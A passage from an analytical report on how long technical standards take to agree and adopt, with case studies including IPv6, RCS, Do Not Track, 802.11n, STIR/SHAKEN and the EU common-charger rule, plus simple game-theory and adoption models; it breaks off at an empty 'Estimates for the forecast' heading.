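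An outside forecaster could not easily have predicted that the ultra-wideband group would give up. Urgent Communications' *A tale of two technologies* noted that 802.11n, the future Wi-Fi 4, had looked just as stuck a few months earlier. The 802.11n group unanimously approved a draft based on a compromise the same week the ultra-wideband group gave up.

### Do Not Track at the W3C

Do Not Track was a browser setting that attached a short signal to each page request, telling websites that the user did not want to be tracked. The W3C formed a working group for it in September 2011. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), the specification of the signal was substantially complete in 2013 and in August 2015 became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage at which the W3C looks for working implementations. All the major browsers could send the signal.

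The group could not agree on what a website had to do when it received a Do Not Track signal. Advertisers and privacy advocates had argued over this for two years when the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the ad industry, left the talks in 2013. Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk* reported that several privacy representatives had already left. The W3C decided to continue and put its answer in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which reached the candidate stage in April 2016.

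In August 2015, the survival calculation, using the IETF's figures and the same assumption about failures, would have given the signal roughly a two-in-three chance of becoming a standard. It would not have accounted for the most important fact, that the companies expected to obey the signal had quit the group two years earlier. When the firms that must act on a specification have left the group writing it, a forecaster should lower the estimate sharply, however far the text has advanced.

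The group closed on 17 January 2019, after 7.3 years, and the W3C published both documents as Notes, which are not standards. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes this to too little deployment and no sign of planned support. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) recounts that Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the following month. By then the setting had become a small privacy risk, because a website could combine it with other browser details to identify the user.

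## Delay from rival technologies and companies that hold out

The ultra-wideband group split because two alliances each wanted their own radio design. Do Not Track failed because the advertisers who were supposed to obey the signal did not want any version of it. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) distinguishes these two problems. When rival camps compete, everyone would gain from a common standard and they disagree only about which one. A holdout is an important company that refuses or delays adopting a standard others accept, sometimes because it gains from staying incompatible. Game theorists call this last case "pesky little brother", after a child who wants to join an older brother who would rather be left alone.

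Rival technologies and companies that hold out can each lead to fragmentation, in which people use incompatible specifications for the same job. (The 2017 paper uses "fragmentation" only for disputes between camps and calls the holdout's version "forking".) But the two problems last for different lengths of time, so a forecaster needs to know which one is present.

### Why two firms can argue for years

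*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the choice between two rival designs as a game with three payoffs. As an invented example, suppose each firm earns 2 if the products stay incompatible, 6 if both firms adopt the rival's design and 10 if both adopt its own. Each firm would rather adopt the rival's design than have no common standard, but it earns 4 more if both adopt its own. The extra 4 may come from patents, a head start in engineering or customers who already use the design.

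*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling such a choice. In a committee, nobody builds anything until the firms agree, so each firm decides at every meeting whether to insist or give way. Economists call this a war of attrition, because the firm that can wait longer wins.

Suppose the committee meets every three months and each lost round costs a firm 5% of what it would eventually earn. Conceding today is worth 6, so waiting one more round costs 0.3. Waiting gains 4 if the rival concedes in the meantime, so it pays whenever the chance of that is above 0.3 / 4, or 7.5%. If a firm is more likely than that to give way, its rival will keep waiting, and if it is less likely, its rival will concede at once. The two are in balance when each concedes with a probability of about 7.5% per meeting:

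chance of conceding per round = *rL* / (*W* − *L*)

Here *r* is the share of value lost in a round, *W* is the winner's payoff and *L* is the loser's. Each firm has a 7.5% chance of giving way at any given meeting, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.925², or 14%. Agreement therefore takes about seven meetings on average, or 1.7 years. If the private gain from winning doubles from 4 to 8, each firm's chance of giving way halves and the average wait rises to 3.4 years.

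In a market, each firm can launch its product whenever it likes. If only one launches, the other follows its design. If both launch in the same round, their products stay incompatible and they earn 2 each. With the same numbers, each firm launches with a probability of about 53% per round, so the process usually ends within two rounds, but 36% of the time it ends with incompatible products. Farrell and Saloner found more generally that committees are slower than markets but more likely to end in agreement.

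Each firm expects to earn only about 6 from the standoff, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If the firms had tossed a coin at the first meeting instead, each would have earned 8 on average.

A coin toss might pick the worse design, though. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) modeled a standoff in which each firm knows the quality of only its own design. The firm with the better design has more to gain from holding out, so it waits longer and wins. The wait is proportional to *v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*, their measure of vested interest. They also found that it can be best to let the standoff run for a while, so that the sponsors of poor designs drop out, and then have a neutral participant pick a winner at random. A government deadline could have a similar effect.

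### When firms can compromise

Real committees also make deals. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, built a model in which members' designs can improve from one round to the next and the member with the best design makes an offer to the others. The offer can include a concession, such as a technical compromise or cheaper patent licences, and everyone has to accept it. A member whose own design loses will accept if

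payoff from the winning design + *γ* × concession ≥ value of carrying on

The factor *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the share of what one side gives up in a concession that reaches the other side as a benefit. Suppose the loser would earn 6 from the winning design, the winner would earn 10, and both value carrying on in committee at 7. The loser then needs a benefit of 1 to accept. If *γ* is 1, the winner gives up 1 and keeps 9, so both accept. If *γ* is 0.25, the winner has to give up 4 to deliver that benefit, which leaves it with 6. It then prefers to carry on too, and the committee meets again.

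Some delay is useful in this model because the designs improve over time. The committee takes longer than it should only if winning brings a private gain and concessions are costly. Simcoe's main predictions are therefore that delay grows as the private gain from winning rises, at least when members are patient, and as concessions become more costly.

### The test on IETF drafts

The IETF was a good place to test this because its membership changed so fast. Its first meeting in 1986 had 21 people, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 (Simcoe 2006, *Delay and de jure standardization*). The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

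Simcoe collected the 2,601 working group drafts from 1993 to 2003 that were revised at least once. For each, he counted the days from the first version to the last.

| Outcome | Drafts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | 1,053 | 774 days |
| Informational or experimental RFC | 553 | 595 days |
| Expired draft | 933 | 487 days |

Another 62 drafts were still unfinished. These figures are means and leave out the final editing stage, so they are not comparable with Huitema's medians.

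Standards could take longer because they are harder to write. Simcoe therefore used the informational and experimental documents as a control group. They go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, and face the same delays from slow chairs and overloaded reviewers. But the IETF does not endorse them and nobody has to follow them, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If commercial interest slows the standards but not the other documents, conflict is a likely cause.

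He measured commercial interest, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", as the share of a group's email domains that ended in .com or .net during the year before the draft appeared. As that share rose from 60% to 100%, standards took steadily longer, while the time taken by other documents hardly changed. In his main estimate, each extra percentage point widened the gap between standards and other documents by 7.8 days. The share rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which would widen the gap by 234 days, about eight months.

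For each extra point, the 7.8-day estimate combines a slowdown of about 4.5 days in standards with a speedup of 3.3 days in the control group of informational and experimental documents. If commercial participation brings useful help to every document, standards would have sped up by the same amount without conflict, and 7.8 is the right figure. If informational documents got faster for a reason that never applied to standards, the true effect is nearer four days. Simcoe's estimates range from 4.2 days, using standards alone, to 12.3 days, using a method that corrects for authors choosing which kind of document to write. Over 30 points, the delay would be between four months and a year.

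The design cannot rule out several other explanations:

- Commercially attractive standards may also be technically harder, in ways that informational documents on the same subject are not. Comparing documents within the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days, so some of the effect may reflect differences between groups.
- Authors can move a contested standard to the informational track. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before it came out as an informational RFC. Moves like this put some of the conflict into the control group and probably make the estimate too low.
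- The main estimate leaves out drafts that never became RFCs, about 40% of the sample. Simcoe added them in a separate model and still found that commercial participation slowed standards relative to other documents.

The evidence on compromise is weaker. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months longer when an author came from a university or a non-profit, and Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with. Within a single working group, the difference was three months and could have been due to chance.

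The published version of *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012, *American Economic Review*) has the same main finding in its abstract, a slowdown between 1993 and 2003 linked to conflicts over who gains. The abstract gives no day counts, so the figures above come from the June 2010 draft.

The effect varied by subject, which is the most useful detail for a forecast. It ranged from roughly zero to 11.7 days per point across the IETF's six technical areas, and it was largest for applications and transport protocols, where companies were inventing new products. The older, lower-level protocols had settled before commercial investment arrived.

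### Rival modems and rival Wi-Fi camps

The eight-month average covers hundreds of drafts, most of which never had two organised camps competing over them. Disputes between camps with products ready to sell can take longer, and the dates of a few are well known.

In February 1997 US Robotics began selling x2, a dial-up modem that could receive data at up to 56 kilobits per second. Rockwell and Lucent backed a rival system, K56flex, which reached shops soon afterwards. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider used the same system. ITU-T's members agreed on a common specification, V.90, in February 1998 and formally approved it that September. The dispute lasted 12 months, or 19 counting to formal approval.

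Both camps compromised on V.90, which combined elements of the two systems, as Farrell and Simcoe note in their 2011 survey. That combination made conceding fairly cheap, as did the fact that owners could use new software to upgrade many of the modems already sold. Both camps were also losing sales every month the contest stayed unsettled, because some buyers waited to see which system would win.

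The market did not settle on one 56K system by itself, though people in the industry had expected it to. *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2004) found that internet providers were less likely to choose a system if more of their competitors had chosen it. The paper suggests that providers' wish to be different kept the market split until a government organisation, the ITU, stepped in. But the ITU talks and the sales contest influenced each other, so this was not simply a market failure that the ITU then fixed. *Coordination costs and standard setting* calls the usual model of a standards war misleading for 56K.

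The fight over 802.11n (Wi-Fi 4) was similar. By autumn 2004 the two leading camps were TGn Sync, whose backers included Intel and Atheros, and WWiSE, whose backers included Broadcom and Airgo. In May 2005 the leading proposal fell short of the 75% of the vote it needed. That October, Intel, Atheros, Broadcom and Marvell announced a joint design that they had worked out in a separate consortium. The IEEE group adopted a compromise in January 2006, ending a deadlock of about 16 months.

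A company whose rival is ready to ship may block or delay a standard to deny the rival a head start, and Farrell and Simcoe's 2011 survey gives Wi-Fi as an example. Shops still sold "pre-N" routers from 2004 and routers based on the official draft from 2006. In June 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that tests products for compatibility, began certifying equipment built to the second draft. Buyers therefore had products that worked together more than two years before the IEEE published the standard in October 2009.

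Despite its 16-month dispute, 802.11n took about as long as the next three Wi-Fi generations did on average, none of which had such a public split. After the compromise, the group still needed almost four years to write the full text and get it through its ballots. A dispute like this delays a standard by less time than the dispute lasts, because engineers keep testing and refining designs while the camps argue.

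### RCS and the cost of one holdout

Mobile operators started work on Rich Communication Services (RCS), a replacement for SMS text messages, in about 2007. They caused the first long delay themselves by launching versions that did not work with one another. Their trade association, the GSMA, did not publish a common specification, the Universal Profile, until November 2016. Google then built RCS into Android's messaging app.

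Apple refused to support it for almost eight more years. iPhone owners already had iMessage, Apple's own encrypted service. PCWPlus' *Már itt az SMS olcsóbb utódja, csak a szolgáltatókra kell várni*, a Hungarian trade report, describes how messages between iPhones and Android phones fell back to plain SMS in the meantime. In a war of attrition, both sides lose by waiting. But suppose Apple earned 10 from staying apart and 6 from joining. It would then have gained from each year of delay, and the other side could not have changed its mind by waiting longer. Apple would have joined only if something outside the dispute changed those payoffs.

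It is not clear why Apple agreed to support RCS. PCWPlus points to pressure from the European Union, and the timing fits. Apple announced the change in November 2023, while the European Commission was considering whether to require it to open iMessage to rival services under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. The Commission decided against this in February 2024, but Apple still added RCS in iOS 18 that September. Either Apple had other reasons, or it had already promised too publicly to withdraw.

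Encryption between Android and iPhone took another 20 months. The technology was not the obstacle, since Google had encrypted messages between Android phones for years, according to Google executive Weber in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today for Android and iPhone* (2026). The GSMA added cross-platform encryption to version 3.0 of the Universal Profile in March 2025. Apple talked about supporting it more than a year before doing so, according to Six Colors' *Apple rolls out encrypted RCS messaging in beta* (2026). The beta version arrived with iOS 26.5 on 11 May 2026.

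RCS encryption is still incomplete. *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains that a conversation is encrypted by default only if the carrier supports both RCS and encryption. Both people's carriers must do so, and *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (Daring Fireball, 2026) expresses doubt that all RCS messages will ever be encrypted. Carriers have joined at different times. In Japan, three carriers supported encrypted RCS messages between Android phones and iPhones by September 2026, two years after Apple first supported RCS (ケータイ Watch, *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内*, 2026).

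### What makes a dispute short or long

| Case | Period of dispute | Time lost | What ended it | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56K modems | February 1997 to February 1998 | 1 year | Compromise at ITU-T | Both camps |
| 802.11n | Autumn 2004 to January 2006 | 1.3 years | Private deal between chip makers, then a joint draft | Both camps |
| Ultra-wideband | September 2003 to January 2006 | 2.3 years | The group disbanded | Nobody |
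| RCS on iPhones | November 2016 to September 2024 | Up to 7.8 years | Unclear, possibly EU pressure | Apple |

The best predictor of how long a dispute will last is who loses money while it goes on. The modem makers and the Wi-Fi chip makers were losing sales or risking them, and they settled in little more than a year. Apple, by contrast, was losing very little. The ultra-wideband camps are a harder case. They also wanted a common market, but each believed it could sell its own design without the IEEE, which gave it less reason to concede.

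Firms accept a compromise much more easily when it requires only a software update than when it makes a finished chip worthless. For this reason, Farrell and Simcoe's 2011 survey suggests starting a standard early, before firms commit to their own designs. But companies put little effort into a standard with no visible market, so the early work depends on universities and government laboratories.

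Involving the firms that have to build the products from the start also helps. Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft were among the original sponsors of USB, and Ericsson, Intel, IBM, Nokia and Toshiba founded the group behind Bluetooth. In *Governing the Anti-commons*, Simcoe (2013) credits part of both standards' success to this early support. Similar small groups that failed are easy to forget, so two famous successes do not show how often the approach works. The approach can also backfire when rival sets of companies form separate groups, as the backers of Blu-ray and HD DVD did before competing over video discs.

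Some disputes between standards never end because the rivals can coexist. Two families of mobile phone technology, CDMA and TDMA, each kept a large share of the world market. Shops accept several kinds of payment card, and a server could in principle support two rival protocols for AI agents. Where supporting several standards is easy, fragmentation lasts longer but does less harm, and a forecaster should not assume that one will win.

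These cases give a rough correction to the publication dates. The figures below are original estimates based on only three contests between rival camps. All three are famous and so probably worse than average, because disputes that engineers settle quickly get little coverage.

If there is no organised rival, no extra time needs to be added. Huitema's 2018 drafts came from an IETF that had been commercial for two decades, so his median already includes ordinary conflict, and adding Simcoe's eight months would count that conflict twice. If there are two organised camps, it is reasonable to add one year to the 25% and 50% dates. Adding two years to the 75% date is reasonable because the ultra-wideband group was stuck for 2.3 years. Huitema's quartiles of 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years then become 3.0, 4.3 and 6.2.

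Rival camps should also lower the chance of success, since one of the three contests ended with no standard. The 60% figure for working group drafts already includes some failures of this kind, so cutting it to 50% seems enough. The chance of publication within 6.2 years is then 0.75 × 0.50, or about 38%. Without rival camps, the same draft would have had a 45% chance of publication within 4.2 years.

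A holdout needs a different correction because it usually delays a standard's wide use, not its publication. The GSMA published the Universal Profile without Apple's support, and the W3C could have published Do Not Track as a standard without the advertisers if enough websites had obeyed the signal. The delay has had no typical length. Apple took almost eight years to adopt the Universal Profile, and the advertisers never accepted Do Not Track. A forecaster who finds a holdout should look for a dated event that would change its incentives, such as a large customer's contract terms or a law like the EU's common charger rule. Without one, the forecaster should considerably raise the chance that the standard never reaches wide use, even if the text is finished.

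## From publication to wide use, with and without a legal mandate

Apple's refusal delayed RCS, but a standard can also spread slowly when no large company opposes it. IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, is the best-documented example. The protocol gives each device a numerical address so that other devices can reach it. IPv4, the older version, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of devices now online. The IETF published the first IPv6 specification in December 1995 and a revised one in December 1998.

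### Thirty years of IPv6

The share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it was 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). That was 30.3 years after the first IPv6 specification. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* (2026) gives the protocol's age as 28 years because it counts from the 1998 revision.

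APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42% for April 2026. Google counts visitors to its own services, whereas APNIC runs tests through online adverts, works out a rate for each country, and weights that rate by the country's estimated number of internet users. The two sources mostly agree about individual countries, so the weighting probably explains the gap. National rates vary widely. Ford gives 73% for France and 10% for Spain.

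Counts of traffic give IPv6 a lower share still. IPv6 carried 29.54% of the web requests that reached Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). That count includes requests from automated programs. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, an email to African network operators, the engineer Bush (2026) objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and put IPv6 at about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. But an exchange point misses much of what users download. A reader commenting on the APNIC article pointed out that large content companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' own networks, so a film that crosses the exchange once may reach thousands of viewers.

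Under a government plan, the share of Chinese internet users on IPv6 rose from 49.11% in 2021 to 77.38% in 2025, according to Gong (2026), *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Yet IPv6 carried only 34.55% of the country's network traffic in June 2026. At the end of 2025, its share of traffic was 70.85% on mobile networks and 32.38% on fixed ones. Mobile operators run most of their own equipment and customers replace their phones often, while a fixed line may end in a router that has not been updated or replaced in ten years.

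IPv6 reached wide use in 2026 by Google's count, but not by most others. Another reader of the APNIC article fitted a straight line to both graphs and found that use had grown by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate, APNIC's figure would reach 50% in late 2028, almost 33 years after the first specification.

### DNSSEC and the need for two groups to act

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical server addresses. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The IETF published the first version in January 1997 and the design in use today in March 2005.

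DNSSEC protects a user only if the domain's owner signs its records and the operator of the user's resolver, the server that looks up names, checks the signatures. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2026) puts the checking rate in 2025 at 36% and the share of domains properly signed at 7%. If the two rates were independent, a random user looking up a random domain would have been protected about 2.5% of the time (0.36 × 0.07).

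By a stricter measure, adoption is even lower. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that about 10% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains, but only 0.54% of all queries were validated end to end. Neither signing nor validation has reached wide use, 21 years after the current design of DNSSEC appeared.

A CircleID article suggests that DNSSEC has spread slowly not only because people doubt its usefulness, but also because turning it on and keeping it on is still harder than it should be. Mistakes can also make a site unreachable. If a company publishes a wrong signature, resolvers that check signatures treat its site as forged and block access to it. In September 2021, a failed attempt to adopt DNSSEC left some customers of the messaging company Slack unable to reach the service for about a day. As more resolvers check signatures,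 DNSSEC protects more visitors, but a mistake also cuts off more of them.

Checking DNSSEC signatures can spread much faster than signing domains, because a few operators serve most users. When the Dutch telecom company KPN switched on validation, it covered 30% to 40% of the country's internet users at once, according to SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers*. No single company can do the same for signing, although a large hosting firm can sign its customers' domains.

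### HTTP/3 and upgrades that a few companies can make

HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, runs over QUIC, which speeds up the connection between a browser and a server. Google was using an early form of QUIC by 2013. Because it made the Chrome browser and ran some of the world's busiest websites, it could install QUIC at both ends and measure the gain itself. The IETF published QUIC in May 2021 and HTTP/3 on 6 June 2022, the same day Cloudflare published *HTTP RFCs have evolved* (2022).

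Four years after HTTP/3 was published, W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technologies websites use, found it on 40.0% of sites on 26 July 2026, up from 38.6% in mid-March. At that pace, HTTP/3 would reach half of websites in early 2029, just under seven years after publication, though four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

By contrast, HTTP/3's share of requests to Cloudflare fell from 22.98% in the third quarter of 2025 to 20.17% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). Part of the fall is due to bots, which grew from 30% to 35% of all requests over the same year. Cloudflare found in 2023 that the bots of search engines and social media sites effectively ignored HTTP/3, which mainly helps human visitors. If no bots used HTTP/3, its share of the remaining requests would have fallen from 33% to 31%.

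Much of HTTP/3's spread has come from default settings. Cloudflare turned it on for customers of its free service, while paying customers have to turn it on themselves. In March 2026, W3Techs found HTTP/3 on 88.8% of the sites that route their traffic through Cloudflare, more than twice the rate for all sites.

Two other upgrades passed half much sooner. TLS 1.3 took two to three years, and encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers took between one and two. NIST published the main standard for this encryption in August 2024, and it protected 32% of requests to Cloudflare a year later and 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Most website owners and visitors did not have to do anything, because Google and Apple turned it on by default in their browsers and large hosting companies supported it on their servers.

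### Who pays and who gains

A rough model explains most of this variation. Suppose an organisation that adopts a standard pays a cost *c*. It gains *a* even if nobody else adopts, and a further *n* if everybody else does. If a share *s* of the others have already adopted, it will join when

*a* + *n* × *s* > *c*

which means that it waits until *s* passes (*c* − *a*) / *n*.

In an invented example, a network upgrade costs 5. An established company gains 1 from upgrading alone and up to 8 more in proportion to the share of other companies that upgrade, so it waits until (5 − 1) / 8, or 50%, of the others have upgraded. A new company has no old equipment to keep using, so it gains 6 from the upgrade alone and upgrades immediately. If new companies make up 30% of the market, adoption stops at 30%, although everyone would be better off if all companies upgraded.

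IPv6 fits this well. APNIC points out that established providers had already invested in IPv4 and wanted a return on it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, could cut their total costs by building on IPv6 from the start. The model even makes IPv6 look more attractive than it is, because the two versions cannot communicate directly. A provider that upgrades has to keep supporting IPv4 until almost everyone else has moved, so most of the gain *n* arrives only at the end. Meanwhile, internet providers have stretched their supply of IPv4 addresses by having many customers share each one.

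DNSSEC has a small *a* and a non-negligible *c* for the owner of a domain, while QUIC had a large *a* for Google from the first day. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs were more likely to succeed when only the two ends of a connection had to change, which is consistent with these two cases.

A law adds a fourth term, *f*, for the fine a company avoids or the legal protection it gains by complying. The threshold becomes (*c* − *a* − *f*) / *n*. In the example, a fine of 4 lowers it to zero. A fine of 2 lowers it to 25%, and since new companies already make up 30% of the market, the established ones would adopt the standard too. A penalty smaller than the cost of complying can therefore work if enough other companies have already adopted the standard. Real companies differ more than this, so adoption usually climbs gradually instead of jumping.

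### Caller ID in the United States

Fraudulent callers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of standards that lets the caller's phone company attach to a call a digital signature that the recipient's company can check. The signing company grades the signature A if it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number, and B or C if it knows less.

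The standards came before the law. An IETF working group wrote STIR, whose main documents came out in February 2018. They allowed the system to be built in many ways, so ATIS, a US telecom industry body, wrote SHAKEN to make everyone build it the same way. The industry also set up an authority that year, the STI-GA, to decide who may sign calls. STI-GA (2026) argues that industry control makes it easier to react quickly and change course.

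In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021 on the parts of phone networks that use the Internet Protocol. The FCC's rules set the minimum as the versions of three ATIS documents that were current on 31 March 2020, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025). ATIS has since revised the documents, but a law has to refer to a fixed text.

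The act also let the FCC grant extensions for hardship. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists them. Small phone companies got two extra years, to June 2023, though the FCC cut that to one year for those without their own network equipment because it considered them a likely source of illegal calls. By the end of 2025 only two hardship extensions remained. Companies that said they could not obtain the necessary credentials accounted for 105 filings (1.13%) in the FCC's database.

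The act itself creates a much larger gap by giving older networks that do not use the Internet Protocol an open-ended delay until someone develops a workable alternative. A call that passes through such a network loses its signature, even if the companies at both ends have complied. If each link between phone companies had an 80% chance of being modern, a call that crosses three links would keep its signature only 51% of the time (0.8³). The FCC concedes that the lost signatures often cancel the value of what other companies have spent.

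The best public data series on call signing comes from TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software and draws its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it. These companies are not a random sample, though the FCC also cites the figures. The share of calls that still had a signature on arrival peaked at 49.3% in October 2024 and fell to 38.2% by July 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025). For part of that period, fewer signed calls arrived even though more companies were joining the scheme. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) attributes this to older links in the network.

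The share then recovered and passed half for the first time in July 2026, at 54.3% (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026*, 2026). It was 54.8% in August (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Wide use came 8.4 years after publication, 6.6 years after the law and 5 years after the deadline.

A signature doesn't guarantee that a caller is honest. Number faking and weak call signing at smaller carriers have made even an A rating less trustworthy, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*. In July 2026, the ten companies whose signed calls contained the highest share of robocalls gave 98.6% of those calls an A.

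The FCC has tried to close the remaining gaps. In April 2025 it proposed giving operators of older networks two years to modernise or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. In May 2026 it proposed repealing extensions and defining the grades in its own rules, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The older rule still appeared in the eCFR, the government's online legal code, in August 2026 (*Caller ID authentication in non-IP networks*).

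### Wiretaps and emergency alerts

Congress has also passed laws before anyone had written the standard. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of October 1994 required phone companies to build networks on which police with a court order could intercept calls, but barred the government from dictating a design. A company that followed a standard from a recognised industry body counted as complying (a "safe harbour"). The FCC could step in if someone complained that the standard was deficient.

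Industry bodies published the standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997, just over three years after the law and ten months before the October 1998 compliance deadline. The FBI thought it left out capabilities the law required, and privacy groups thought it allowed too much. Manufacturers had no compliant equipment ready, so the FCC moved the deadline to June 2000. The FCC also ordered extra features, lost part of the resulting court case, and eventually set a June 2002 deadline for those features.

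No public data series shows how many networks complied over time. A 2004 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general reported an FBI estimate that carriers had activated the software on 10% to 20% of landline switches, compared with about 90% of the newer wireless switches. Cost was one reason for the difference. Congress had authorised $500 million for changes to equipment installed before 1995, but carriers had to pay for changes to later equipment themselves.

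Mobile emergency alerts followed a similar order with less conflict. The Warning, Alert and Response Network Act of October 2006 created a system for sending official warnings to mobile phones. A committee of carriers, officials and other experts recommended a design within a year, and the FCC adopted the main requirements in 2008. The detailed specification for connecting carriers to the government's system was ready in December 2009, which set the deadline 28 months later, on 7 April 2012.

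Carriers did not have to take part, but the law protected those that did from lawsuits over the alerts and required the others to tell their customers. All the large carriers joined, and the FCC did not postpone the general deadline. Many older handsets could not receive the alerts, so the service spread as people bought new phones. For the first nationwide test, in October 2018, officials expected to reach about 225 million phones, roughly three-quarters of the total. Wide use therefore came between 2.3 and 8.8 years after the specification.

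In both cases the standard took about three years from the passage of the law, close to the 3.3 years in Huitema's 2018 sample. Two cases are weak evidence, but a legal mandate does not seem to speed up the writing of standards.

### The common charger in Europe

In 2009 the European Commission persuaded most of the large phone makers to sign a voluntary agreement on a single charger, based on the micro-USB plug. Companies could comply by offering an adapter, as Apple did. The agreement lapsed in 2014 after one extension. It had worked for most of the market, and according to the Commission the number of charger types fell from 30 to three over about a decade.

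In August 2014 the industry group behind USB published the specification for USB-C, a better plug. By 2018 about half of the chargers sold with phones in the EU used micro-USB, 29% used USB-C and 21% used Apple's Lightning connector. USB-C's share probably passed half around 2020, about six years after publication and before any law required it.

The Commission decided that further voluntary promises would not get Apple to adopt USB-C. In November 2022 the EU adopted a directive that made USB-C compulsory on phones and several other devices from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from April 2026. A senior Apple executive had already acknowledged that the company would have to comply, and the iPhone switched in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline. The evidence that a law moved Apple is much stronger for USB-C than for RCS. The law did little to spread USB-C among other makers, most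 of which had already switched.

### The US government's OSI purchasing rule

Mandates can also fail. In the 1980s many governments expected the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols to replace TCP/IP, the protocols of the early internet. ISO published the overall model for OSI in 1984. In August 1988 the US government issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which listed the OSI protocols that federal agencies had to ask for when buying network equipment from August 1990.

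GOSIP governed what agencies bought but did not require them to use it. Agencies could obtain waivers, and they could order TCP/IP alongside OSI. OSI products were scarce and expensive, while TCP/IP came with many computers at no extra charge and already connected agencies to universities and suppliers. In the model's terms, both *a* and *f* were small, and the *n* was on TCP/IP's side. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement and let agencies choose other protocols.

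The Defense Department had earlier ordered its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, a little over a year after the IETF's predecessors published the final specifications. Some sites needed a few more months. But the department ran the network and could cut off anyone who did not switch. No buyer of office equipment had that power over the whole computer market.

### What the mandates changed

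| Case | Standard published | Law or rule | First deadline | Extension | Half of use reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | December 1995 | No general law | – | – | March 2026 by Google's count |
| DNSSEC | March 2005 (current design) | No general law | – | – | Not yet |
| HTTP/3 | June 2022 | None | – | – | Not yet |
| Wiretap capability (CALEA) | December 1997 | October 1994 | October 1998 | To June 2000, and June 2002 for extra features | No public date; landlines later than wireless |
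| Caller ID (STIR/SHAKEN) | February 2018 | December 2019 | June 2021 | To 2022 or 2023 for small companies; open-ended for older networks | July 2026 |
| Emergency alerts | December 2009 | October 2006 | April 2012 | None | Between 2012 and 2018 |
| Common charger (USB-C) | August 2014 | November 2022 | December 2024 | None | About 2020 |
| GOSIP | 1984 (OSI model) | August 1988 | August 1990 | Requirement dropped in 1995 | Never |

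The successful laws most clearly ended Apple's holdout over chargers and gave phone companies a deadline for caller ID and emergency alerts. With a deadline, a company that would adopt a standard if others did can expect them to adopt it too. CALEA's safe harbour also gave phone companies a reason to help write the standard, since one they had agreed among themselves would protect them.

Engineers in industry bodies wrote the technical rules in all five cases, whether Congress or the EU acted before or after them. When the standard came late or proved contentious, as with CALEA, the deadline was pushed back, as has since happened with parts of the EU's AI Act. The laws also did not achieve full coverage. Five years after its deadline, caller ID has reached just over half of calls, because companies with old equipment had the highest costs and also got the most generous exemptions.

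The three mandates that came after the standard was published also had different results. Congress chose a caller-ID system that the industry was already building, and the EU chose a plug that most phone makers had adopted, but GOSIP required products that hardly anyone was selling. Products already on the market are therefore a better sign that a mandate will succeed than a published standard is.

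### Estimates for the forecast

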